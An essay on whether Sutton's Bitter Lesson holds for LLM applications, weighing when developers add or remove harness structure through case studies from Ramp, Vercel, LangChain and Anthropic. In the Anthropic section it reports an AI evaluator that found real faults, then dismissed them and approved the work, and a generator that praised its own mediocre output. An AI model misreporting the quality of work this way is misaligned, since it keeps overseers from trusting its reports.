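# Does the Bitter Lesson hold for applications built on large language models?

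## What does the Bitter Lesson say, and what is structure in an LLM application?

In his short web essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of artificial intelligence research and concluded that general methods which exploit growing computing power end up far ahead of systems built on human knowledge of a subject. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, broadly fit that conclusion because they were produced by machine learning on a very large scale. But developers who want an LLM to do a particular job often add human knowledge of the job, in the form of instructions, special tools, fixed steps and checks, and this frequently works. It is not obvious whether this counts against Sutton's conclusion, as an example from a video game shows.

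In May 2025 Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the role-playing game Pokémon Blue. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 406 hours of play. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes software that helped the model by reading part of the game's memory, keeping a map of every tile the player had explored, and calling a second instance of Gemini every 25 turns to criticise the play. Victory Road, a cave late in the game, has four puzzles about pushing boulders. Gemini solved two and then slowed down, so the developer added a tool only for boulder puzzles, which was another instance of Gemini with a prompt that explained how boulders move.

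Then in June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same generation of games, from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with helper tools.

This is a poor experiment because the game, the model and the surrounding software all differ between the two runs. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the software around Claude changed fairly often and that the game is too long and expensive to make a rigorous benchmark. Still, the help probably mattered in 2025. In the competition that Karten and Grigsby's group ran that year, which more than 100 teams entered, no leading model got far through the opening of Pokémon Emerald without elaborate software around it. So the developer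 may well have been right to write the boulder tool, and Sutton may also be right.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton rests the lesson on four historical observations, in this order:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and researchers find it personally satisfying.
3. In the long run the benefit levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
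4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton grants that expert rules "always" help in the short term, which people who cite the essay as a warning against such rules tend to overlook. If a developer adds a boulder tool and the model then gets through the cave, the result fits the essay's short-term prediction but doesn't yet show whether the tool will help in the long term.

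The short term and the long term differ in the price of computing. Sutton starts from Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip, and generalises it to an exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Researchers mostly work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that can't.

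The essay contains no formula, but a calculation with invented numbers shows what its argument requires. In this example, expert rules immediately raise a system's score by 10 points. Each later doubling of computation adds 1 point to that system and 3 points to a general system without the rules. The general system closes the gap by 2 points with every doubling and draws level after five, at 32 times the original computation. If the price of computing halves every two years, that takes ten years on a constant budget. If both systems instead gained 3 points per doubling, the system with the rules would keep its 10-point lead however cheap computation became. Sutton's conclusion therefore requires both that computation becomes cheaper and that the rules limit how much a system gains from it.

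Sutton thinks that building in knowledge and relying on computation usually conflict, though he allows that they "need not run counter to each other". Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method until general techniques no longer fit it well. The first two reasons concern people and the third concerns the design of the system, so a careful designer could in principle avoid all three, but Sutton claims that in practice designers seldom have.

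In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two techniques that seem to scale without limit. A program that searches generates possible courses of action, follows each some way ahead, and picks the one that comes out best. On a faster machine, it can examine more possibilities or look further ahead. A program that learns adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples or the results of its own attempts, such as games against itself. More computation lets it take in more examples and adjust more numbers. Both kinds of program can use the extra computation without anyone writing down anything new about the subject. A hand-written rule about where to put a rook doesn't improve when the computer gets faster.

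The essay's first example is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent their careers encoding human understanding of the game. The example is less clear-cut than Sutton suggests, because Deep Blue also used human knowledge. Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that it examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak but judged them by some 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One of these, about rooks placed behind certain pawns, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid and guesses that a system with no such knowledge would have lost to it in 1997. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing itself, which is much better evidence for Sutton. The gap also shows how long the short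 term, in which built-in knowledge helps, can last. Nielsen fairly complains that a method that wins "ultimately" might win in five years or in a hundred.

Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from data. These statistical systems needed much more computation, but they won. Over the following decades statistical methods took over language processing in general, and deep learning later used even less built-in knowledge and still more data.

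Sutton tells similar stories about the board game Go and about computer vision, and the vision example shows that Sutton accepts some built-in structure. Modern vision networks, Sutton writes, use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in an image, which is a design choice made by people. Sutton wants designers to build in "meta-methods", procedures by which a system can find things out for itself, and to leave out what people have already discovered. Much of the argument about LLM applications is over whether a given component is a meta-method or a piece of existing human knowledge.

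### The model and the harness

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers set those values by training the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Both stages are learning in Sutton's sense, and both use computation before anyone uses the model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. It rises when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or when a program asks it the same question ten times and compares the replies.

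By itself, the model takes in text (and often images) and produces text. It has no memory from one call to the next, and it stops after one reply, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can write a request to look something up in a database, but other software, called the harness, has to carry the request out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. Hugging Face's glossary separates "scaffolding" (the instructions, tool descriptions and format the model works from) from the "harness" that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*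 uses the two words interchangeably, which is simpler.

In one turn of the loop, the harness typically assembles a prompt from the task, the standing instructions, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request to use one of the tools. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit.

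Some applications leave the model less freedom. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path through the model calls, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Suppose a company wants to reconcile its suppliers' invoices, which means checking each supplier's charges against what the company ordered and received. A workflow would always extract the lines of the invoice, compare them with the order and then with the delivery record, and write a report. An agent would get the task and access to the records, and could choose where to start.

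Decomposition means splitting a task into parts, each handled by a separate model call or agent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that checked an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract. The system split the work into eight small actions, such as reading the contract's rates and validating the tax, and several agents voted on the result of each action. When one of five agents got a column wrong while adding up the discrepancies, the system increased the number of agents to nine, and they voted eight to one. The system found an overcharge of $234.18. A planner inside the system produced the eight actions, so a person need not write the decomposition. Using five agents on each of eight actions requires forty runs, compared with one for a plain question to the model, so some of the benefit may come from the extra inference compute rather than the decomposition.

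### Five kinds of structure

Invoice reconciliation is a good example because it has definite answers. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents, includes a small reconciliation task. The agent must match six invoices line by line against purchase orders and goods receipts, list every discrepancy, and post to the accounts only the invoices that match completely. A developer might add five kinds of help.

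Some structure supplies **facts the model lacks**, such as how large a price difference a company lets pass. No amount of general intelligence will reveal such a fact. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests this situation by requiring a system to flag suspicious invoices without providing the rule for deciding which ones are suspicious. The available examples omit several types of fault, so the builder has to ask the customer for the rule. Commercial systems contain many such facts. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a reconciliation agent that takes account of tolerances, limits, earlier invoices and logic specific to one customer.

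**Tools.** The model needs a way to read the purchase orders and post an invoice. A developer can provide a plain database query or a purpose-built function that takes an invoice number and returns the matching order lines.

**Prescribed procedure** is structure in which the developer writes down how to do the job, either as instructions in the prompt or as fixed steps in code. It is the kind of structure closest to what Sutton had in mind, and it can go wrong sooner than his phrase "always helps in the short term" suggests. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling an invoice for $45,000. The agent's written procedure prescribes a standard process for anything under $50,000, but the company's current policy requires the procurement department to review everything over $25,000. The supplier's record also carries a flag that calls for this review, but the procedure does not mention the flag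 and the agent does not act on it.

**Checks on results.** A few lines of code can test whether the subtotal and the tax add up to the stated total. *FinBalance* (2026), an accounting benchmark, also lists mismatches in how a payment is split among invoices, which jurisdiction's tax rules apply, and how foreign-currency bills are settled. Other checks test whether an action took effect. In the AGIBenchmark task, the first attempt to post an invoice returns only "submitted", so the agent has to look in the ledger to learn the invoice's actual status. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats this as the purpose of a verifier, which tests whether the work was done instead of relying on the model's report.

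**Limits on what the system may do.** The harness might refuse to post any invoice that fails the match, or hold every payment above a certain sum until a person approves it. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), an essay by the software engineer Addy Osmani, stresses the difference between telling an agent to do something and having the system enforce it. Code can block an action even when the model ignores an instruction in the prompt.

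The same item can fall under several headings. The $25,000 threshold is a fact about the company, but it becomes part of a procedure when it is written into the instructions and a limit when code uses it to stop a payment. A component's role in the system matters because a stronger model might make a step-by-step procedure unnecessary and still be unable to infer the threshold.

Each of the five kinds of structure can also be either domain-specific, meaning it encodes how to do one sort of task, or general, meaning it would serve any task.

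| Kind | Domain-specific, for invoices | General |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The price difference allowed for each supplier | A search tool over all the company's documents |
| Tools | A function that finds the order behind an invoice | A database query, or a shell for running commands |
| Procedure | "Compare the goods receipt before you check the tax" | "Make a plan and keep notes in a file" |
| Checks | Subtotal plus tax must equal the total | A second model call that reviews the answer against the task |
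| Limits | No posting unless all three documents agree | A maximum number of steps; an isolated machine to work on |

Sutton's objection bears mainly on the middle column. A shell or a file of notes contains nothing that people have discovered about invoices, and looks more like the meta-methods that Sutton recommends. The Pokémon project moved from one column to the other within months. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the run through Pokémon Blue, the project dropped the specialists for path-finding and boulders, and gave the model general means to define its own helper agents, run code and keep a notepad. The paper calls the old specialists hand-authored. But according to the Gemini report, the model had written most of the text of their prompts, so the human largely supplied the judgement that boulders needed their own tool.

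A test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, so measuring how much the structure adds requires a baseline. The usual baseline is a minimal harness, which gives the model a few general tools and prescribes almost nothing about method. Minimal harnesses still vary in how much help they give. The one in *Continual Harness* supplies the screen, the buttons, a generic prompt and a text map of nearby tiles, while Anthropic's run with Fable 5 had no map. The map compensates for current models' weak spatial reasoning, so the *Continual Harness* baseline already includes a little of the help it is meant to exclude.

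## How do developers add structure, and why do they later remove it?

Developers usually start with a model and some instructions, watch where it goes wrong, and add a part to the harness for each kind of failure. When a better model comes out, some of those parts no longer help but still cost money, and others stop the new model from doing things it has become good at. Developers then have a reason to remove these parts, but it is easy to miss.

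### Adding a part for each failure

The method depends on an evaluation set, which is a fixed collection of test tasks with a way of scoring the results. The set can be small. Becker (2026), in *Eval-driven agent development*, a workshop at Anthropic's developer conference, started from an agent that worked only some of the time and wrote ten test cases for it. For an agent that reconciles invoices, one round of the loop would go like this:

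1. Run the agent on every test invoice and save the traces. A trace is the full record of a run, with each message, tool call and result.
2. Read the traces and write down what went wrong in each.
3. Sort the notes into kinds of failure and count how often each kind occurs.
4. Add a tool, an instruction, a step or a check that deals with the most common kind.
5. Run the whole set again, to see whether the failure has gone and whether anything that used to work has broken.

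Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, explain how to do the reading and sorting. They want an expert in the subject to read at least 30 traces before looking at an AI agent's suggestions, and to concentrate on the first failure in each trace, because early mistakes cause later ones. For example, if the invoice agent opens the wrong purchase order, it will report price differences that don't exist, and an extra check on prices wouldn't fix the original mistake. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces, and the expert can stop reading when new traces reveal no new kinds of failure.

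The structure a developer adds depends on how the agent failed. *Agent Harness Engineering* gives some typical examples. If the agent didn't know about a convention, the developer writes it into the instruction file. If it ran a destructive command, the developer adds code that blocks the command. If it got lost in a 40-step task, the developer splits the work between a planner and an executor. Unlike the research programmes that Sutton criticised, these repairs don't require a theory of how the model ought to think. But after enough rounds of repair, the harness contains a lot of human knowledge about the job.

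*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) shows the loop on a larger scale. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, tested its coding agent on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in areas such as debugging, machine learning and biology. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex throughout. Several AI agents read the traces in parallel, and another agent combined their findings into proposed changes.

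In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain added instructions to plan, build, run tests and compare the results with the original task. It also added code that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work. In other failures, the agent kept making small variations on the same broken approach, more than ten times in some traces. LangChain therefore wrote code that counts the edits to each file and eventually suggests a different approach. It also gave the agent a map of its working folders and warnings when time was running out.

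The score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more tasks out of 89. Some of that gain may not carry over to other work, because LangChain found the failures and measured the improvement on the same tasks. Trivedy warns against changes that fit one task too closely, but reports no score on tasks outside the benchmark. Inference compute also affected the score, and the choice of reasoning setting could move it by almost as much as the whole improvement. With the model's reasoning at its highest setting throughout, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9%. One setting lower, it scored 63.6%. The final 66.5% came from using the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one in between.

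Many teams are less systematic than this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems that were in use or being piloted. It found that 75% of teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions among live users. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams et al., 2026) found a move towards defining the evaluation early and using it to guide development. But it covered only developers of software engineering agents, and code is easier to test than most kinds of work.

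Anthropic warns that a team without an evaluation set discovers failures only once the system is in use, and that each fix tends to cause new failures. But in the study by Lyu and colleagues, tests sometimes became the standard of correctness merely because they existed. The loop repairs the failures that the tests reveal, so a harness can score well and still have faults that nobody thought to test for.

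### Ramp's file converter

Ramp sells software for managing company spending. When a customer joins, Ramp wants to read the transactions from their previous card provider, which arrive as a CSV file (a table stored as plain text). Every provider arranges its columns differently. In the talk *Scaffold Wisely*, Ramp's head of applied AI describes three ways to convert any such file into Ramp's format (Sengottuvelu, 2025).

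The simplest approach is to write a separate converter for each of the 50 most common providers. A programmer downloads a sample file from each, looks at its columns and writes the code. This uses no LLM and almost no computation, but when a provider changes its format, the converter breaks and someone at Ramp has to repair it.

The next design is a workflow in which ordinary code goes through the columns one at a time and uses a model to identify what each contains, such as a date, an amount, a merchant or an employee's name. The code then copies each column to the matching place in Ramp's format. This can handle a provider whose format no programmer has looked at, but the programmer has still decided in advance that the task is to label columns and copy them. If a file had separate columns for payments and refunds, they might need to be combined, which the workflow would not do even if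 it labelled both correctly.

In the last design, the model gets the file, the required output format, a place to run code and a test that checks the result. It can look at any rows in the file and write its own conversion program. Running this agent once per file didn't work, but when Ramp ran it 50 times in parallel, it was very likely to work and handled many different formats.

Sengottuvelu gives no success rates, but if each attempt succeeded only 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeded would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Ramp also has to recognise the successful attempt, so the result depends on the test. A test that only checked for valid dates would accept a table that gave the date of payment instead of the date of purchase, and 50 attempts would produce more such tables than one. So although the agent needs no human knowledge of how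 to convert a file, it still relies on human knowledge of what a correct conversion looks like.

Sutton describes a similar exchange, in which search replaces hand-written rules. By Sengottuvelu's rough estimate, the 50 runs use 10,000 times as much computation as the separate converters. They would probably still cost less than a dollar, and a failed file costs Ramp far more than that. Sengottuvelu accepts that careful engineering works better when the amount of computation is fixed. But the agent is attractive because it should improve whenever an AI company releases a better model, even if Ramp does no further work on it. In the talk, Sengottuvelu doesn't test this prediction or compare the three designs on the same files.

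### Martin's research assistant

At Ramp, the older designs needed more maintenance and covered fewer cases. The engineer Lance Martin had a worse problem with Open Deep Research, a program that searches the web and writes a report on a question. Its structure kept it from using the new abilities of newer models.

Martin had tried building agents in 2023 and found that models called tools unreliably and could take in only a little text at a time. So in late 2024 he released a workflow instead. One model call turned the user's question into a list of report sections. Workers then researched and wrote all the sections at the same time, and the program joined the results. He built three assumptions into the code: that a research question divides into report sections, that writing the sections in parallel is worth it for the speed, and that a model shouldn't call tools because it will make mistakes.

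Within months, models had become much better at calling tools. Developers were also adopting the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, which gave models more to call. Martin's workflow made no tool calls, so it could not benefit from either change. It also divided every question into sections, even when the question called for another approach. A better model could have written better sections but could not have changed the approach, because the workflow fixed it in advance.

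Martin then rebuilt the program as a group of agents that could use tools and plan the research as they went. The reports were still disjointed because the agents wrote their sections in parallel. For example, an agent writing about the cost of a technology could not see what another agent was writing about its uses, so the two might repeat or contradict each other. Martin had removed the ban on tools and the fixed plan, but had kept the parallel writing from the old design without reconsidering it.

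In the next version, several agents still collected material, but a single model call at the end wrote the whole report from all of it. This version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a test for research agents, which put it in the top ten at the time. Martin gives no scores for the earlier versions, so it is unclear how much moving the writing to the end contributed. The final program also has a fixed structure, since the research always comes first and one model call then writes the report. That structure lets the model plan the research and avoids the fault Martin had found.

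### Anthropic's application builder

Anthropic's experiments with long coding tasks give a fuller record of developers adding parts to a harness and later removing them. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Prithvi Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a harness that builds a complete web application from a request of one to four sentences.

Rajasekaran's three-agent harness grew out of an earlier one for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As that model approached the limit on how much text it could take in, it tended to rush to finish its work, which Anthropic called "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier part of the conversation didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the model's context entirely and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't rush, so Rajasekaran left the resets out of the new harness.

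A planner expands the user's request into a full specification. Rajasekaran told it to leave out technical details, because a wrong decision at that stage would affect everything built on it. A generator then writes the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agree in writing on what would count as finished. They agreed on 27 criteria for one sprint, which covered the level editor of a game-making program. The evaluator then opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades the sprint on several criteria. If any grade falls below a threshold, the generator has to try again.

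The evaluator is a separate agent because the model tended to praise its own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. Separating them wasn't enough, because in early runs the evaluator found genuine faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for places where its judgement differed from a human's and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the evaluator's marking was reasonable. This was the same loop of reading failures and adding instructions, applied to one part of the harness.

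Rajasekaran asked both the harness and a single agent, each running Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its central feature was broken because the characters on the screen did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although the character sank into platforms and got stuck behind a wall. The evaluator had caught faults such as a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag.

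Only the harness produced a working game, but each system ran just once, and the person who judged the results had built the harness. The harness also cost 22 times as much. The $191 difference would have paid for about 21 more attempts by the single agent, one of which might have worked. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) present the harness as an expensive experiment and don't recommend it as the normal way to build an application.

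Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness, first by removing much of it at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect, a method called ablation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, and the new model made some parts unnecessary.

| Part | Failure it dealt with | What happened to it |
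|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish near its context limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | The model lost its way during long builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The generator alone attempted too modest an application | Kept with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The generator approved its own faulty work | Kept with Opus 4.6, but it tests a whole build instead of each sprint |

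With the simpler harness, Opus 4.6 built a music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70. The first round of building lasted more than two hours and wasn't divided into sprints. The planner cost 46 cents and the evaluator's three inspections cost $10.39, but the evaluator's criticism also led to two more rounds of building that cost $42.77. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

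We can't conclude from the two bills that removing the sprints saved $75, because the programs were different. Rajasekaran writes that the context anxiety disappeared with Opus 4.5, but Prabaker says in the talk that Opus 4.5 had it and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. The team has published no scores for the individual removals, so the table records one engineer's judgement of which parts still helped.

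Rajasekaran found that the evaluator is a waste of money on tasks well within what the model does reliably, but still catches real faults on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. Opus 4.6 extended that ability, and developers can respond by attempting harder tasks. Anthropic's post therefore ends with the opinion that better models change which harnesses are useful without reducing the number of useful ones. The music program fits that opinion, since it was a more ambitious request than a game maker and still needed correction.

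### How a useful part becomes a bottleneck

Rajasekaran concludes from this work that every component of a harness contains an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and that the assumption can quickly go out of date. Martin's workflow was based on the assumption that models were bad at calling tools, and Anthropic's resets on the assumption that the model would rush. Both assumptions were right at first but became wrong when a new model arrived.

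"Every component" is a slight overstatement. Even a perfect model would need facts about a company, such as the price difference it accepts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which Martin wrote after joining the company, also recommends asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, partly because of the damage a mistake would do. But the principle fits most prescribed procedures and many special tools.

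An outdated guess may only add delay and expense, as an unnecessary context reset does, because the model can still do the work. But a guess that leads to a ban on tool calls limits what the system can achieve, however good the model becomes. Sutton's argument depends on structure limiting further gains in this way.

Developers can impose such a limit without intending to. Many harnesses pass the full result of every tool call back to the model, even when it needs only one column of a large table. Opus 4.6 was already able to write code to filter these results, but it had no opportunity to do so under this arrangement. When Anthropic let it filter the results with code before reading them, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

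The best-known account of removing structure comes from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. In *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, Qu explains that Vercel expected the model to get lost in the structure of the database, join tables wrongly and invent table names. To prevent this, Vercel built 17 tools, including some for searching the data catalogue, finding how tables connect and checking query syntax. It had to adjust them again for every new model. Vercel then replaced them with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that runs database queries, and let the model search through the files that describe the data.

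Vercel tested the old and new versions on five questions, both with Claude Opus 4.5. The number of correct results rose from four to five, and the average time fell from 275 seconds to 77. Vercel reports the first change as a rise from 80% to 100%, which is accurate but reflects a difference of only one question. The reported step counts also seem inconsistent. The old version supposedly averaged about 12 steps, but it took 100 on one question, which alone would bring the average to at least 20. Perhaps the average leaves that question out. The saving in time is large enough to be believable, but five questions are too few to establish that the new version is more accurate.

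Vercel removed its guesses about how the model in d0 should look things up, but kept much of the human knowledge the model needed to find. This knowledge is in files that define each business measure and explain how the tables connect. Qu says the new design works because these files are well organised and clearly named. With poor documentation, the agent would only produce wrong queries faster.

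Later tests also point to limits. *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, an account of work by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust, concludes that for well-structured data, querying the database directly is still the quickest method and uses less text than searching through files. The shell was more useful for exploring and for checking results. The testers also had to correct five ambiguous or wrong answers in the evaluation set.

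Other companies report similar simplifications. Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* says that the same change cut the cost of summarising a sales call from about $1.00 to $0.25 and improved the summaries. GitHub reduced the default tools of its Copilot assistant from 40 to 13 and reported higher success rates on coding benchmarks with two models. In the same announcement, GitHub also added structure by introducing two new systems for grouping tools and choosing among them.

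LangChain's improvement came from adding parts and Vercel's from removing them, but the two don't really conflict. LangChain mostly added general habits, such as testing the work before stopping, while Vercel mostly removed special tools for finding things in its own data. Company accounts are a risky basis for a rule, though. Companies choose which projects to write about, and they probably wouldn't publish a blog post about a simplification that ruined a product. They also have products to sell. LangChain offers the software that recorded its traces, Vercel offers the isolated machines on which d0 runs its commands, and Anthropic offers the model. And these companies rarely change one thing at a time or give both versions the same budget, as a controlled comparison of harnesses would. So although their accounts are good evidence of why developers add and remove parts, they are only weak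 evidence of how much either helps.

### Chung's rule

If structure helps now but gets in the way later, the difficulty is knowing when to remove it. In an April 2024 guest lecture for *Stanford CS25*, Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that researchers should add the structure that the current level of computation and data requires, and remove it later because it will hold back further improvement. Martin later applied this rule to applications.

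Chung explained this with a graph of performance against computation. As in Sutton's account, a highly structured method starts ahead and a less structured one later overtakes it. Chung added a third method, with even less structure, which needs far more computation before it works at all. Someone with a moderate amount of computation today should choose the middle method, even though the least structured one may eventually be best. So the rule doesn't recommend removing as much structure as possible immediately. For example, Sengottuvelu demonstrated an email program in which a model does nearly all the work of the usual server software and decides what to show after every click. It was very slow and, as Sengottuvelu admitted, barely worked.

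The lecture was about the design of models, and one of Chung's examples was BERT, a language model from 2018. At the time, researchers cared a lot about tests in which a system only had to label text, such as by marking it positive or negative. BERT was designed for such tasks, without the ability to generate text. This restriction made the problem much easier, and BERT scored well. But Chung thinks the restriction is of little use in the long run, and today's assistants all depend on generating text.

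Application developers have less time to adapt than researchers do. Chung estimates that the computing power available for the same money grows about tenfold every five years, which gives researchers some time to adjust. An application developer gets the combined effect of more computation, more data and better training methods on the day a new model comes out. Martin's assumption about tool calls was out of date within a few months.

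Chung also observed that researchers are good at adding structure and bad at removing it, because an addition can earn them a publication and a removal usually can't. In a company, a developer may not know which parts still matter. Rajasekaran had to remove parts one by one to find out. Martin advises developers to write down what the design assumes, review those assumptions as models improve, and build from small pieces that are easy to take apart. An evaluation set also helps, because the tests that justified adding a part can show whether the system still needs it. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied had no formal benchmark.

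Leaving the structure unchanged is also risky. Developers adjust their instructions and checks to how a particular model behaves, so a better model that behaves differently can make the whole system worse. Developers interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described agents that began to plan and use tools differently after the provider updated the model, although the team had changed nothing. One team in Pan and colleagues' study kept its old models running alongside the new ones because an upgrade could break its agents.

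## Does the success of structured applications contradict the Bitter Lesson?

Since developers often improve their applications by adding human knowledge to the harness, a reader who takes Sutton's essay as a warning against this could reasonably object that the warning is false. The objection runs as follows:

1. According to the Bitter Lesson, systems with built-in human knowledge lose to general methods.
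2. Many LLM applications succeed because developers built human knowledge into them.
3. Therefore the Bitter Lesson is wrong about LLM applications.

The first premise leaves out how long a harness helps. Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help at first, so a harness would contradict him only if it kept helping as computation became cheaper. In several of the company accounts, parts of the harness soon stopped helping.

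The second premise is partly true, but it overstates the role of domain knowledge. LangChain's gain, for example, came mainly from general habits. Even where developers did add knowledge of the job, the comparison differs from Sutton's. In the speech recognition contest of the 1970s, rules about the vocal tract competed with a statistical method, whereas the rules in an invoice agent are added to a model that a general method produced. The rules improve the agent, but it couldn't exist without the model. So the success of the combination doesn't show that knowledge is more effective than computation.

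This defence is limited, because structure around a model can still hold it back, as Martin's ban on tool calls did. Sutton also doubts that LLMs are a clean example of a general method. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that an LLM could be the starting point for such a system. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that in practice it always has been, because people get locked into it. If he is right, both the model and the harness will eventually be replaced, but a developer can't use that forecast to judge whether next year's LLM will still need help with boulders.

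### The trouble with "eventually"

The objector can reply that a product has to work for its current customers. Drew Breunig makes this case in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025). He argues that computation is a constraint for people who build applications, and that slightly less accuracy at a fraction of the cost is often the best choice. This is good advice, and it is compatible with Sutton's argument. A developer is right to build a tool that pays for itself in six months, even if the next model makes it useless.

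A more serious complaint is that nobody could refute a claim about what happens "eventually". Whenever structure still works better, a defender of the lesson can answer that there isn't enough computation yet. Nielsen points out that a defender could also dismiss a counterexample by saying it isn't AI. In integer factorisation (finding the prime factors of large numbers), for example, human insight into algorithms has achieved far more than faster hardware. But excluding factorisation for this reason would limit AI to the problems on which human understanding has done badly, which would make the lesson true by definition.

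Breunig also notes that Sutton's examples all have goals that are easy to measure. A chess game has a winner, and anyone can check a transcript against the recording. Many organisations can't clearly define good work, and search and learning both need a goal that someone can score. So the lesson may apply late, or hardly at all, to some kinds of office work.

Still, part of Sutton's claim can be tested before the general method wins, because he says that the benefit of built-in knowledge levels off first. In the earlier example of a system with a 10-point head start, an observer could have seen the gap closing after one or two doublings of computation, without waiting for the fifth. A fair test has to fix the number of model generations in advance, because otherwise defenders of the claim can always ask for one more.

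### Three claims under one name

People use "the Bitter Lesson" for at least three claims, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The research claim is that a field should put its effort into finding ways to use more computation, because over decades research programmes that do this overtake those that encode what experts know. The solution claim is that particular hand-written methods, such as a rule for valuing rooks or a fixed order for checking an invoice, stop helping as computation grows and then get in the way. The harness claim, which is much broader, is that a strong enough model needs almost nothing around it, so any elaborate harness is a mistake.

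Sutton's essay supports the research claim most strongly, since its evidence is the history of whole fields. It also supports the solution claim, because Sutton prefers meta-methods to built-in discoveries. But he doesn't trace how long individual rules stayed useful. *Ring-Zero* (2026) does so for a hand-designed reward used in training models to reason by trial and error. A model with 104 billion parameters (adjustable values) needed the reward to learn to set out its answers clearly and check them. A model with a trillion parameters learned to do both without it. This compares only two models, and the reward was part of training rather than a harness, but the result resembles what happened to Anthropic's context resets.

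Sutton's argument gives the harness claim little support. Search is one of his two favoured methods, and it needs something to generate the options, keep track of them and choose among them. Ramp's harness, for instance, ran a simple search of 50 attempts at each file. Even researchers who cite Sutton in favour of simplicity don't usually go as far as the harness claim. *SimpleEvol* (2026), a paper on using LLMs to invent problem-solving rules, cites him against elaborate hand-designed ways of managing the candidate rules, but its own system still runs the model in a loop.

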